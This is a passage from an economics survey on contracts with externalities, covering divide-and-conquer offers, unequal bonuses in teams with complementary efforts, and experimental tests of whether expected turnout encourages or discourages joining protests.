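Only one of the two benefits in each pair reduces what the developer pays, so larger benefits do not always make participation cheaper. If the café's presence added 4 to the store's gain instead of 1, the developer would still sign the store first and pay just as much. If each business added 3 to the other's gain, the total benefit would be the same as in the original example, but the developer's net cost would rise from 1 to 3. Winter reports both results in *Contracting with Asymmetric Externalities*. More unequal externalities let the principal pay less, but larger total externalities do not necessarily do so.

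### Importance and valuation

Sakovics and Steiner (2012) asked whom to subsidise when players differ in how much they value others' participation (v) and in how much their own participation matters to others (θ). A player's gain from joining rises by v times the θ of every other participant. According to Chan, they found that the principal should start with the players whose v/θ is lowest, who matter a lot to others but care little whether others join.

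This rule follows from comparing players in pairs. If player 1 comes before player 2, the principal can charge player 2 for a benefit of v₂θ₁. In the opposite order, she can charge player 1 for v₁θ₂. Player 1 should therefore come first if v₂θ₁ > v₁θ₂, or equivalently if v₁/θ₁ < v₂/θ₂. Each player has a single ratio, so these comparisons cannot form a cycle.

Chan extends the rule to networks in which players benefit only from those they have links with, and shows that a player's position in the network does not affect the ranking. Suppose one firm has links to three others, and each link is worth 2 to the firms at both ends. If the central firm joins first, the principal can charge the other three 2 each. If it joins last, she can charge it 6. The total is the same because central firms give more benefits but also receive more.

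For a public good, importance doesn't affect the ranking either, and the principal ranks the players by v alone, starting with those who value the good least. People who refuse still enjoy the good, so the effects two players have on each other's gains are in the same ratio as their valuations, however much each contributes. Chan applies this to an employer who pays workers not to join a union, which weakens the union for everyone. The employer should start with the workers who benefit least from the union, such as highly skilled ones, or with those on low wages, even if other workers matter more to the union.

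The best order also depends on how the principal pays. Halac describes a model she published with Kremer and Winter in 2020, in which a firm raises capital and pays investors only if its project succeeds. In her example, the project is certain to succeed with 30 units of capital, has a two-thirds chance with 20 and a one-third chance with 10. Investors can earn 10 per cent elsewhere.

Suppose one investor has 20 units and another has 10. If the larger investor comes first, it must be willing to invest alone, so it needs a return of 15 per cent if the project succeeds. The smaller one can count on the larger one and accepts 10 per cent. The firm pays returns of 3 and 1, a total of 4. If the smaller investor comes first, it needs 30 per cent and the larger one needs 10 per cent, so the firm pays 5. The first order costs the firm less, so in this model the larger investor gets the better rate.

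Concentrated wealth also makes capital cheaper. The firm pays 4.5 if two investors have 15 units each, and 3 if one investor has all 30. In Chan's model, by contrast, the principal makes fixed payments that do not depend on whether a project succeeds, and the size of an agent's contribution does not affect the ranking.

### How pessimistic to be

Divide and conquer rules out every equilibrium except full participation, at a cost to the principal of 15 in the rising profile. Chan shows that the principal may want the same contracts even if she is less pessimistic about which equilibrium the players will reach. Suppose they always reach the one with the highest potential, which is also the one a global game selects when the errors are small. If the principal charges the four players a total of T, the potential of full participation falls from 1 to 1 − T, while that of nobody joining stays at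 0. She can therefore collect at most 1, which is exactly what the ranked contracts bring in.

If she expects something worse than this for every set of contracts she might offer, she can't collect more than 1, and the ranked contracts still guarantee her that amount. They are therefore optimal under every belief more pessimistic than potential maximisation. Chan proves this for all games with a weighted potential function, a single function whose change when a player switches, multiplied by a number specific to that player, equals the player's gain. The principal ranks players by this number, starting with the lowest. Players may encourage some people and discourage others, within limits. The result does not cover three-way cycles like those that can arise in Bernstein and Winter's tournaments, because they have no such function.

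If the players are identical and play the potential-maximising equilibrium, the principal can charge each of them the same 0.25, the average of the four gains, and collect 1. She can collect the same total more safely with the ranked contracts.

The result no longer holds if the principal is more optimistic. Chan gives a two-player example in which, under any rule for choosing equilibria that is no more pessimistic than potential maximisation, the principal could earn more than the ranked contracts give her. Real people may be somewhat more optimistic, as participants with public information were in the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues. That experiment had no principal, but if people behaved similarly in the rising profile, a principal could charge each player somewhat more than 0.25.

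The principal has more reason to fear the worst equilibrium when the players prefer it. If the principal charges all four players 4 in the rising profile, they get 9 each when they all sign and 0 when nobody does. Segal thinks that if the players can talk to each other, the principal may reasonably expect them to coordinate on signing. The buyers in the exclusive-dealing example, however, are better off if they all refuse. Segal shows that when signers harm others and the incentive to sign rises with the number of signers, agents who can agree on a joint plan that no subgroup would want to abandon end up in the equilibrium with the fewest signers, so the principal's worst case is the natural prediction.

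The principal's choice also depends on how much she values participation itself. Suppose she thinks that if she charges everyone 4, either all four will sign or nobody will. If she cares only about the fees and is choosing between this plan and the ranked contracts, she should choose the ranked contracts when the chance that nobody signs is above 94 per cent. If full participation is also worth 100 to her, the threshold falls to 13 per cent. A government that badly wants a vaccine or a payment system to spread therefore has more reason to guard against nobody signing than a seller who only wants the fees.

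Ranked contracts also work only if offers are public, since each player must know what offers those ranked earlier have received. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium when offers are private and an agent who gets an unexpected offer assumes that the others' offers have not changed.

The problem largely disappears if contracts can depend on how many people sign. In the rising profile, the principal could offer every player the same contract, which pays 3 to a sole signer and 1 each to two signers, and charges 1 each to three signers and 4 each to four. If she adds a tiny bonus, signing is the better choice whatever the others do, and she collects almost 16. Rohlfs's suggested price for a new network, which rises in proportion to the number of subscribers, works similarly. But Chan points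 out that many real principals can only offer contracts that don't depend on what other people do.

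## From 2004: Bonuses in teams whose members' efforts reinforce each other

An employer often can't make pay depend on effort. It sees whether a product launch succeeded but not who worked hard on it, so it can only offer bonuses for a successful launch. Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003), published in a journal in 2004, studies what bonuses an employer should offer to be sure that everybody works. It shows that people with the same job and the same ability may need very different bonuses, even though they all end up working.

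### One project, three people

Each of n team members either works, at a personal cost of c, or shirks at no cost. If k members work, the project succeeds with probability p(k), which rises with k. A member whose bonus is b gets it only if the project succeeds. When k others work, that member's gain from working is

D(k) = b[p(k + 1) − p(k)] − c.

The difference p(k + 1) − p(k) is what one more worker adds to the chance of success. If it grows with k, the team has increasing returns and D rises, so the members' efforts are strategic complements. If it shrinks, D falls. Segal's principal could move D up or down by a flat amount, whereas a bonus multiplies each step in p, so a larger bonus also makes D steeper.

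Winter's main example shows how increasing returns can arise. Each member has one task, and the project succeeds only if every task does. A task always succeeds if its owner works on it and succeeds half the time otherwise. For a team of three, the project's chance of success is therefore 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 when zero, one, two or three members work. A member's work adds less when colleagues neglect their tasks, because the project is then more likely to fail anyway.

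Suppose working costs 1 and each member's bonus is 2, for a total of 6. Then D is −¾, −½ and 0, so with a tiny addition to the bonus, everybody working and everybody shirking are both equilibria. Each member expects a payoff of 1 if everybody works and ¼ if everybody shirks.

To rule out the shirking equilibrium, the employer can divide and conquer, with bonuses instead of fixed payments. Suppose the members are Eva, Finn and Gita. Eva's effort alone raises the chance of success by only 1/8, so she needs a bonus of 8. Finn's effort on top of hers raises it by 1/4, so he needs 4, and Gita's effort on top of theirs raises it by 1/2, so she needs 2. These bonuses total 14 and make everyone working the only equilibrium. If the employer insists on equal bonuses, it has to pay all three 8, or 24 in total, because with any smaller equal bonus, everyone shirking is still an equilibrium.

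When everybody works, Eva, Finn and Gita expect 7, 3 and 1 after their costs. Gita gets the same as she would with equal bonuses of 2, and all the extra money goes to the other two.

In this example the employer doesn't care which member gets the 8, but tiny differences in their costs would decide it. In lecture slides with the same title, Winter (2024) gives the three members costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the cheapest bonuses are then 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004 respectively. The member who must be willing to work alone needs a bonus of 8 times their cost, so the employer gives that position to the member with the lowest cost. The next member's cost is only 0.001% higher, but their bonus is about half as large.

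### Why increasing returns go with unequal bonuses

Winter proved that the cheapest bonuses are all different if and only if returns are increasing. Here is one way to see it. Let

t(k) = c/[p(k) − p(k − 1)],

the smallest bonus for which a member would be the kth person to work, and suppose that indifferent members work. Everybody working is then the only equilibrium without randomising exactly when, for every k from 1 to n, at least k members have bonuses of t(k) or more.

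1. Suppose the condition holds and only m members work, where m is less than n. At least m + 1 members have a bonus of t(m + 1) or more, so one of them must be shirking, and that person would rather work. No such outcome is an equilibrium. If everybody works, the condition for k = n means that nobody wants to stop.
2. Suppose the condition fails, and take the smallest k for which it does. Let the k − 1 members with the highest bonuses work while the others shirk. Everyone with a bonus of t(k) or more is already working, so no shirker wants to join. The condition holds for k − 1, so no worker wants to leave either. This is an equilibrium in which some people shirk.

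The kth-highest bonus therefore has to be at least t(k), and because it can't be lower than the bonuses below it, it also has to be at least t(k + 1), t(k + 2) and so on up to t(n). The cheapest scheme sets it equal to the largest of these numbers. If returns are increasing, t falls as k rises, so the largest is t(k) and all the bonuses differ. If some member adds no more than the one before, then t(k + 1) is at least t(k) for some k, and the kth-highest and next-highest bonuses are the same. All the bonuses are equal exactly when the last member to work adds no more than anyone else.

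The table applies this to three technologies, again with a cost of 1.

| Chance of success with 0, 1, 2, 3 working | t(1), t(2), t(3) | Cheapest bonuses that guarantee work by all | Total | Total if work by all need only be one equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 8, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 1/8, 5/8, 7/8, 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 24 |
| 1/8, 3/8, 1/2, 1 | 4, 8, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 18 | 6 |

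The middle row has decreasing returns. A bonus of 8 makes D equal to 3, 1 and 0, so everybody works whatever the others do and, as in Segal's model, ruling out bad equilibria costs nothing extra. In another simple team model, Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008), in *Asymmetric Treatment of Identical Agents in Teams*, also find that it is best to treat identical people unequally when their contributions are complements, and equally when the contributions are substitutes or independent.

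### Cheaper ways to get everybody to work

The employer pays 14 instead of 6 to guard against the worst equilibrium. Winter's slides show that equal bonuses of 2 are enough if the members can agree to switch together, because each gains ¾ when all three move from shirking to working.

Suppose instead that the team members behave as players in a global game do when the errors are small, so each works if the average of D(0), D(1) and D(2) is positive. Equal bonuses of 3.43 are then enough, for a total of 10.3. With fixed payments, ranked contracts gave the principal as much as she could get from players who reason this way, but with bonuses they cost her 3.7 more. This is because Eva's bonus must be big enough that she would work even if nobody else did, and that bonus pays her 8 when everybody works.

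The bonuses cost even less if the members act one after another and each sees what the earlier ones did. Gita, who goes last, needs a bonus of 2 and works only if both others have. Finn knows this, so if Eva has worked, his own effort raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 1, and a bonus of 1.33 is enough. Eva's effort raises it from 1/8 to 1, so she needs only 1.14. The total is about 4.5, and this time the person who goes first earns the least.

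### Equal and unequal rewards in the laboratory

Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, tested the theory at the University of Bonn. Participants in groups of three chose whether to work, which cost 90 points, or to shirk. Each member earned a fixed reward for every unit the group produced. They made this choice six times with the same partners and rewards.

In the version with complements, the group produced 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when zero, one, two or three members worked. In the version with substitutes, it produced 20, 55, 80 or 100. The rewards per unit were either 4 for everyone or 3, 4 and 5, which the experimenters assigned at random. Both sets of rewards add up to 12. With complements, that is more than the 10.7 needed to guarantee that everyone works when rewards are unequal, but less than the 13.5 needed when they are equal.

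With complements and equal rewards, D is −10, 10 and 50 when zero, one and two others work, so everybody working and everybody shirking are both equilibria. With unequal rewards, the member paid 5 gains 10 by working alone, the member paid 4 then gains 10 by joining, and the member paid 3 gains 15 by joining both. With substitutes, the member paid 3 would lose 30 by joining the other two.

| Technology | Rewards | Who should work in equilibrium | Share of decisions to work |
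|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 4, 4, 4 | Everybody or nobody | 72.2% |
| Complements | 3, 4, 5 | Everybody | 91.7% |
| Substitutes | 3, 4, 5 | Only those on 4 and 5 | 65.3% |

Participants on the lowest reward worked in 88.9 per cent of their decisions when efforts were complements and in 22.2 per cent when they were substitutes, although the reward was the same in both cases.

The evidence that unequal rewards did better than equal ones is weaker. Only 11 groups had equal rewards and 12 had unequal ones, and a difference as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The gap in the first round was smaller, 78.9 against 88.9 per cent, and could easily have been chance. However, participants' expectations of one another fit the theory. With unequal rewards, 83 per cent expected both partners to work, compared with 62 per cent with equal rewards. The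 problem therefore seems to have been uncertainty about whether partners would work, which Winter's employer pays to remove.

### When the firm can redesign the work

The employer pays 14 instead of 24 if the same three steps in the chance of success are ordered from smallest to largest rather than largest to smallest. Goerg and colleagues conclude that a firm should design projects so that workers' efforts are complements. But a firm that can also choose the size of the steps can do better.

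Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, gives the example of two consultants, Alice and Bob, who must produce an analysis and a report. The chance of success equals the completed share of whichever task is further behind. If Alice does the analysis and Bob writes the report, one person's work achieves nothing without the other's, so neither would work alone for any bonus. If each does half of both tasks, the chance of success is 0, ½ or 1 when zero, one or two people work. If working costs each of them 1, a bonus of 2 then makes it worthwhile for each, whatever the other does.

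Hatakeyama proves that a firm free to choose any technology would have each of n members add 1/n to the chance of success, and would offer everyone a bonus of nc. For three members with a cost of 1, that is 3 each, or 9 in total. In the proof, each bonus is at least the cost divided by one of the steps in p. The steps add up to at most 1, and the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when each step is 1/n. With these bonuses D(k) is 0 for every k, so the firm removes the complementarity that made unequal pay worthwhile.

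A firm that could rely on its workers to reach the good equilibrium would want the opposite. If the project almost certainly fails unless everybody works, a bonus of just over 1 each is enough to keep all three working, but not to get them started.

The equal-pay result depends on how freely the firm can choose its technology. If an idle team still succeeds one time in eight, as in Winter's example, even steps cost 10.3 rather than 9. Many projects can't be cut into equal pieces that work separately. Hatakeyama notes that costly or restricted choices of technology lie between his case and Winter's.

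### Equal bonuses for unequal workers

Differences between workers can also make equal bonuses optimal. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) keeps Winter's assumption that every task must succeed but lets members differ in how often their task succeeds when they shirk. Suppose Ivan's task succeeds half the time when he shirks and Julia's two-thirds of the time, and working costs each of them 1. Julia's effort matters less, so she needs a bonus of 3 even if Ivan works. Ivan would need only 2 if he could count on Julia to work, but he has to be willing to work even if she shirks, which takes 3. This extra 1 exactly offsets the lower bonus that his greater productivity would allow, so the two bonuses are equal.

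A member's effort raises the chance that their own task succeeds by an amount m, which is 1/2 for Ivan and 1/3 for Julia. Hoffman and colleagues show that equal bonuses are optimal for a larger team when m follows this kind of pattern, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Greater differences in productivity can either narrow or widen the differences in pay. If Julia's m were also 1/2, the bonuses would be 4 and 2. At 1/3 they are equal, and at 1/4 Ivan's would be 2.67 and Julia's would be 4.

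Hoffman and colleagues apply this to American basketball. In the 2021–22 season, every player on the championship team got the same playoff bonus of $371,233, despite large differences in productivity and regular pay. The productivity pattern that would make equal bonuses optimal closely matches the player data. This is weak evidence for the theory, because Hoffman and colleagues chose two numbers to fit a smoothly falling curve, and a league that cared about simplicity or team spirit would also pay equal bonuses.

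*Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) examines what an employer gives up if it has to limit inequality. It lets payments differ only up to a fixed ratio, like the wage ratios some organisations use. In the example with Eva, Finn and Gita, a rule that no bonus may be more than twice another would lead to bonuses of 8, 4 and 4. These total 16, compared with 14 without the rule and 24 with equal bonuses.

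Chen, Castiglioni and Li (2025), in *Fair Team Contracts*, instead require contracts to be free of envy, meaning that no member would gain from swapping payments with another once everyone had adjusted their effort to the swap. When efforts are substitutes or independent, the employer can make up to about 1.445 times as much profit under this rule as with equal pay.

### Effort that comes in degrees

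Most people choose how hard to work as well as whether to work. In *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026) study teams whose members choose their level of effort and whose employer pays them according to how the project turns out. If one member works a little harder, colleagues whose efforts are complements work harder too, which encourages others in turn. Dasaratha and colleagues call the total effect of the extra effort on the team's performance, including these reactions, the member's centrality. It is like Vives's multiplier but differs from person to person.

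When payments are set optimally, the product of three quantities is the same for every member who is paid: what the member's extra effort adds directly, the member's centrality, and how strongly the member responds to money. If the product were higher for one paid member than for another, the employer could improve performance by moving some money from the second to the first.

One of their examples has a team of four. Two members are productive on their own but do little for their colleagues, while the other two produce little on their own but help their colleagues a lot. When complementarities are very weak, the productive pair gets about sixteen times as much as the helpful pair. As complementarities strengthen, the gap closes, and eventually the helpful pair gets much more. In *Contracting With Synergies*, Edmans, Goldstein and Zhu (2012) similarly find that firms can benefit from giving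 strong incentives to people whose effort makes their colleagues' work easier. They suggest that this could explain why some firms give shares to ordinary employees.

The model of Dasaratha and colleagues seems to contradict Winter's on one point. They find that strong complementarity across a whole team makes pay more equal. If one member's effort counts twice as much as another's in the team's output, their pay ratio is 4 to 1 when one's effort can easily replace the other's (an elasticity of substitution of 2). The ratio falls to 2 to 1 at an elasticity of 1 and about 1.4 to 1 at ½, and it approaches equality when neither can replace the other at all.

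Dasaratha and colleagues assume that the team reaches the equilibrium the employer prefers. If Winter's employer could assume that, it would also pay its identical workers the same bonus, 2 each. It pays them unequal bonuses to rule out the equilibrium in which everybody shirks, whereas bonuses in Dasaratha and colleagues' model differ because the workers themselves differ.

When team members choose between working and shirking and their contributions are complements, an employer who can count on its favourite equilibrium gains nothing from giving more complicated instructions, such as telling people to work only some of the time. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*. Such instructions can help when the contributions are substitutes.

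### Does unequal pay harm morale?

The obvious objection to Winter's bonuses is that Gita will be unhappy when she finds out what Eva earns. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, thought such worries were overblown. Goerg and colleagues quote him as saying, "You build strong teams by treating individuals differently."

There is evidence against him. Soubeyran, Quérou and Gueye (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Distribution of Rewards*, cite studies by Card, Cohn, Breza, Dube and their co-authors which found comparisons with colleagues affect job satisfaction, performance, attendance and decisions to quit. Grosch and Rau (2020) report a British survey in which more than a third of financial professionals thought top managers' bonuses were unjustified and caused resentment.

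Suppose the members in the three-member example resent colleagues who can expect to do better, and mind each point of the difference a tenth as much as losing a point of their own. Gita then shirks under bonuses of 8, 4 and 2, because working would mostly put Eva further ahead. Ranked bonuses of about 8.12, 4.74 and 3.05, totaling 15.9, would get everyone to work again. All three bonuses rise, and the gap between the highest and lowest narrows.

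Envy makes equal bonuses even more expensive. Someone who works while two others shirk for the same bonus is worse off than both, because they avoid the effort. Each bonus has to rise from 8 to 9.6, for a total of 28.8. Mild envy is therefore a reason to make the bonuses somewhat less unequal, but not to equalise them.

Soubeyran and colleagues find the same pattern in a more general model where people dislike inequality and the employer rewards effort directly. Rewards are all higher and less unequal than they would be for selfish workers, but if workers already dislike inequality, a stronger dislike can make rewards more unequal. If workers are also altruistic and always pleased when a colleague gains, their rewards are lower and more unequal than those of selfish workers.

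Winter's theory could have failed in the Bonn experiment if participants disliked earning less than their partners. Goerg and colleagues calculated that nobody would work for rewards of 3, 4 and 5 if participants minded each point they were behind a partner more than a sixth as much as losing a point. If only the member on 5 worked, that member would earn 110 while the two shirkers earned 160 and 120. By shirking too, that member would earn 100 but stay ahead of both. Participants on the lowest reward nevertheless worked 88.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as those on the highest, who worked 97.2 per cent of the time.

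But chance decided who got the low reward, so participants had no employer to blame. They were strangers who spent about 70 minutes together and earned around €7 each. Unlike employees who feel badly treated, they couldn't quit, refuse to help or complain. The experiment shows that people will work for less than an identical partner gets, but it gives little evidence of how long they would put up with it.

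Goerg and colleagues suggest that firms often make unequal rewards acceptable by attaching them to titles such as "team captain", or to seniority, so that everybody can expect to receive the top reward eventually. A firm could also keep its bonuses secret, but then Finn could not check that Eva has a reason to work.

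## From 2012: Testing whether incentives rise with participation

Goerg and colleagues set the payoffs in their experiment, so they knew whether the incentive to work rose with the number of others who worked. Outside the laboratory, researchers can't observe D(k). They see only who joined and who didn't, and have to infer from that whether each person's gain depends on how many others join.

### Why similar behaviour proves little

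Suppose 1,000 pairs of neighbours decide whether to join a march. Half of the pairs live near the route, and each of these people has an 80 per cent chance of going. The other half live far away, and each of them has a 20 per cent chance. Nobody cares what their neighbour does. On average, both people go in 340 pairs, neither goes in 340, and only one goes in 320. Someone whose neighbour marches therefore has a 68 per cent chance of marching too, compared with 32 per cent for someone whose neighbour stays at home. A researcher who does not know where people live could mistake this gap of 36 percentage points for complementarity.

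The same thing happens when people choose their friends. If keen marchers make friends with other keen marchers, friends behave alike even if they don't influence each other.

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described another difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour depends on its members' characteristics, so the two move together, like a person and a mirror image. For example, a researcher might find that an extra point of political interest raises a student's own chance of protesting by 2 percentage points, and that an extra point in the classmates' average interest raises it by another 2. Students may be responding to turnout, with each 10-point rise in the class's turnout raising a student's own chance by 5 points. Or they may ignore turnout but be persuaded by interested classmates who talk about politics. Both explanations fit the data, but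 they imply different policy effects. If free transport directly raised everybody's chance of going by 10 points, turnout would rise by 20 points under the first explanation and by 10 under the second.

Even when people do influence each other, comparing those whose friends join with those whose friends don't gives the wrong size for that influence. *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games* (Graham and Pelican, 2023) illustrates this kind of game with two friends deciding whether to go to a concert. Suppose each friend has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to go alone and a 60 per cent chance of being willing to go if the other does, and their tastes are unrelated. If each would go only if the other did, both stay at home. Then both go 27 per cent of the time, one goes 24 per cent of the time, and neither goes 49 per cent of the time. Each person goes 69 per cent of the time when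 the friend goes and 20 per cent of the time when the friend doesn't. That gap of about 50 points is larger than the 30 points a friend's company adds, because the friend may be going partly because of you.

### What several equilibria reveal

Manski noted that the problem might be easier to solve if a group could settle at more than one level of participation. De Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, turned this idea into a test. In their model, a player's gain from joining is a basic return, plus δ for each other player who joins, minus a cost that only that player knows. D(k) rises with k if δ is positive and falls if δ is negative. The test needs three main assumptions.

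1. Among games whose observed circumstances are the same, one player's private cost says nothing about another's.
2. The players in each game follow some equilibrium, and which one they follow does not depend on their private costs.
3. The researcher sees many independent games with the same payoff rules.

The researcher does not need to know the distribution of the costs or how often the players follow each equilibrium.

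If all the games follow the same equilibrium, the players' choices are uncorrelated because each choice depends only on a private cost. If different games follow different equilibria, a player with a positive δ joins more often in the equilibria where the others join more often, so the choices are positively correlated. If δ is negative, the correlation is negative.

Suppose two players' private costs of joining are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.36. If joining is worth 1 when the other joins and 0 otherwise, each player joins with probability 20 per cent in one equilibrium and 80 per cent in another. If joining is instead worth 1 when the other stays out and 0 otherwise, there are two equilibria in which one player joins with probability 80 per cent and the other with probability 20 per cent.

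| Incentives | Equilibria in the data | How often both join | How often both would join if choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | Half the games follow each | 34% | 25% |
| Substitutes | Half the games follow each | 16% | 25% |
| Complements | All follow the 20% equilibrium | 4% | 4% |
| Substitutes | All follow the same one | 16% | 16% |

The last two rows show the test's main limitation. If the data contain only one equilibrium, there is no correlation and the test cannot give a sign. It can also fail for a single player. In a three-player example from de Paula and Tang, players 2 and 3 join with probabilities of 78 and 1 per cent in one equilibrium and swap these probabilities in the other. Player 1 joins with a probability of 6 per cent in both, so the test gives no sign for player 1.

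The first row has the same frequencies as the neighbours who lived near the route or far from it. So if the players know something relevant that the researcher has missed, the test can find complementarity that does not exist. A finding of substitutes is less prone to this error, because shared circumstances usually push players in the same direction.

When there is only one equilibrium, a researcher can test whether the incentive to join rises with participation by using something that directly affects only the other players, such as a rival's labour costs. In one of de Paula and Tang's simulated games, changes in the other players' circumstances raise the expected number of them who join from 0.88 to 1.45, and player 1's chance of joining falls from 32 to 21 per cent. Nothing about player 1 has changed, so the fall must be a response to the others.

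De Paula and Tang applied the test to American radio stations, which choose whether to play commercials at five minutes to the hour. If rival stations play theirs at the same time, listeners have less reason to switch station. But if every station plays them together, listeners may turn to a CD or the television. The data cover 59 days in 2001, with about 6,500 observations for each of four hours of the day, and De Paula and Tang tested the three largest stations in each market. From 4 to 6 pm, when many people are driving, the stations' choices were positively correlated, which indicates complementarity. At midday and in the evening, the test could not rule out a single equilibrium. The evidence for complementarity was strongest in the smallest markets.

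Stations might also have responded to the same news on the same day, so De Paula and Tang compared a station's choice on a given day with its rivals' choices on the previous days. They still found evidence of multiple equilibria from 4 to 6 pm. Lasting differences between towns, such as local scheduling habits, could still explain this result.

### Telling students who else will march

An experiment can avoid these problems by changing what people expect others to do. Political protest is a good subject because, in theory, expecting a larger turnout could make people either more or less likely to join. Marchers may feel safer and enjoy themselves more in a large crowd, but people who stay at home also benefit if the protest succeeds, and one more marcher matters less when many others go.

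Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Protests as Strategic Games* that many recent models assume complementarity, but that earlier evidence did not test this assumption. Studies had found that an online social network increased protest in Russia, as did mobile phones in Africa and classmates' participation in Chile. Each of these could have raised the turnout people expected, but it could also have helped them learn when and where to go or persuaded them of the cause.

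Cantoni and colleagues studied Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week before, they asked university students whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. The true share was 17 per cent. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after it they asked everyone whether they had gone. 1,234 students completed the study.

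The same information raised some students' expectations and lowered others', so Cantoni and colleagues analysed the two groups separately.

| Students who had guessed | Effect on the turnout they expected among other students | Marched if not told | Marched if told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 points | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 points | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

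Students were less likely to march if they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that fewer did. Across both groups, the decisions showed strategic substitutability: a one-point rise in expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 points.

The result rests on only 37 marchers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction is better supported because it was the same in both groups, and the differences were larger than random assignment alone would usually produce. Students might have lied about marching, but they seemed willing to answer direct questions about more sensitive topics, such as Hong Kong independence. Learning that a march is popular may also make people think better of the cause, a problem that Cullen's experiment with robots shared. That would have made the students' incentives look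 complementary, which is not what the experiment found.

### Protests in Germany

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, ran a similar experiment around a climate protest. Two weeks beforehand, they recruited 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities and gave a random selection of them information that changed the turnout they expected. They later asked who had taken part. Decisions to join were again strategic substitutes, meaning that people were less likely to join when they expected higher turnout, and the effect was about as large as in Hong Kong.

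Hager, Hensel and colleagues, in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, found that expected turnout had both positive and negative effects on participation. They recruited 1,464 people through Facebook advertisements before two protests by the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Some supported the AfD and others the left-wing counterprotests. Each person saw a randomly high or low turnout forecast for their own side and for the other side. The forecasts were 5,000 or 10,000 people in Berlin and 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt.

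AfD supporters who saw the high forecast for their own side were less likely to say they would go, while supporters of the counterprotests were more likely to. Neither side responded to the forecast for its opponents.

| Experiment | Sample | Effect of expecting a larger turnout | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantoni and colleagues | 1,234 students in Hong Kong | 0.55 points less likely to march, per extra point expected | Substitutes |
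| Jarke-Neuert and colleagues | 1,510 potential climate protesters | 0.67 points less likely to take part, per extra point expected | Substitutes |
| Hager and colleagues, right | AfD supporters | 6.1 points less likely to intend to go, if shown the high forecast | Substitutes |
| Hager and colleagues, left | Supporters of the counterprotests | 5.8 points more likely to intend to go, if shown the high forecast | Complements |

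The German party-political results are mostly about intentions. Hager and colleagues also asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but few did so in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. In Berlin, left-wing supporters who saw the high forecast sent significantly more photographs. Right-wing supporters who saw it sent fewer, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Why the signs might differ

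Each experiment measures D(k) over only a small range of k. In the four-player example with the hump-shaped profile, the gain from joining is −2, 3, 1 and −1 when zero, one, two and three others join. Raising players' expectations from zero other participants to one would lead more of them to join, but raising them from one to two might lead some to drop out. Cantoni and colleagues accept that even the march they studied might show the opposite sign at a different turnout. The students in their experiment expected about 155,000 marchers, so few would have worried about marching alone.

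The range of k cannot fully explain the German results, though. In Berlin, both sides saw forecasts of either 5,000 or 10,000 participants for their own protest, yet they responded in opposite ways. If they believed the forecasts, their incentives must have differed.

Hager and colleagues suggest that left-wing supporters had more social reasons to attend than AfD supporters. They had attended more protests (6.1 on average, against 4.8), knew more people who had protested, and were more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs organised a procession with music for the counterprotest, while the AfD offered speeches. Most Germans also disapproved of the AfD, so its supporters may have expected a larger protest to attract more attention and therefore more scorn. These explanations are tentative, because Hager and colleagues did not plan the tests in advance and the two sides also differed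 in age and sex.

A large crowd does not always make people safer either. Suppose police break up 5 per cent of small marches and 40 per cent of large ones, and arrest 20 per cent of the people in a small march they break up and 5 per cent of those in a large one. The risk of arrest is then 1 per cent in a small march and 2 per cent in a large one. But if the police break up every march, the risk is 20 per cent in a small march and 5 per cent in a large one. Students in Hong Kong expected a crackdown to be more likely if more people marched. Cantoni and colleagues therefore expect decisions to protest to be substitutes more often under governments that tolerate small protests, and complements more often where any protest is illegal.

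They also found signs of free riding and of a wish to stand out. More altruistic students were more likely to march, as we would expect if marching is a contribution to a public good. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought often had especially radical friends, who might have been impressed by their commitment to a small march. Both motives fit a movement that marches every year and needs to show its strength. Cantoni and colleagues think complementarity is more likely in a single uprising that will either topple a government or fail.

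People may also respond differently to friends than to strangers. The Hong Kong experiment changed what students believed about hundreds of fellow students, but each student probably already knew whether their close friends would march. A student could want to go with friends and still feel less needed in a large crowd.

An experimenter can study the effect of a person's own group by varying how many of its members take part. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, did this in Hong Kong by giving students indirect incentives to attend a protest and varying how many students in each subject and year received them. Students who attended because of the incentives were more likely to protest again a year later, though their political views had not changed.

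### Estimating and targeting without choosing an equilibrium

Governments and campaigners often need to know how strong complementarity is as well as whether it exists. The estimate can depend on which equilibrium the researcher assumes people follow. In the concert example, the two friends stayed at home if each was willing to go only with the other. Graham and Pelican generalize this by assuming that people follow the equilibrium with the fewest participants, which makes it possible to estimate very large games. They use it to study links between 116 households. Each household decides whether to form a link with each of the others, so the game has more than 13,000 decisions.

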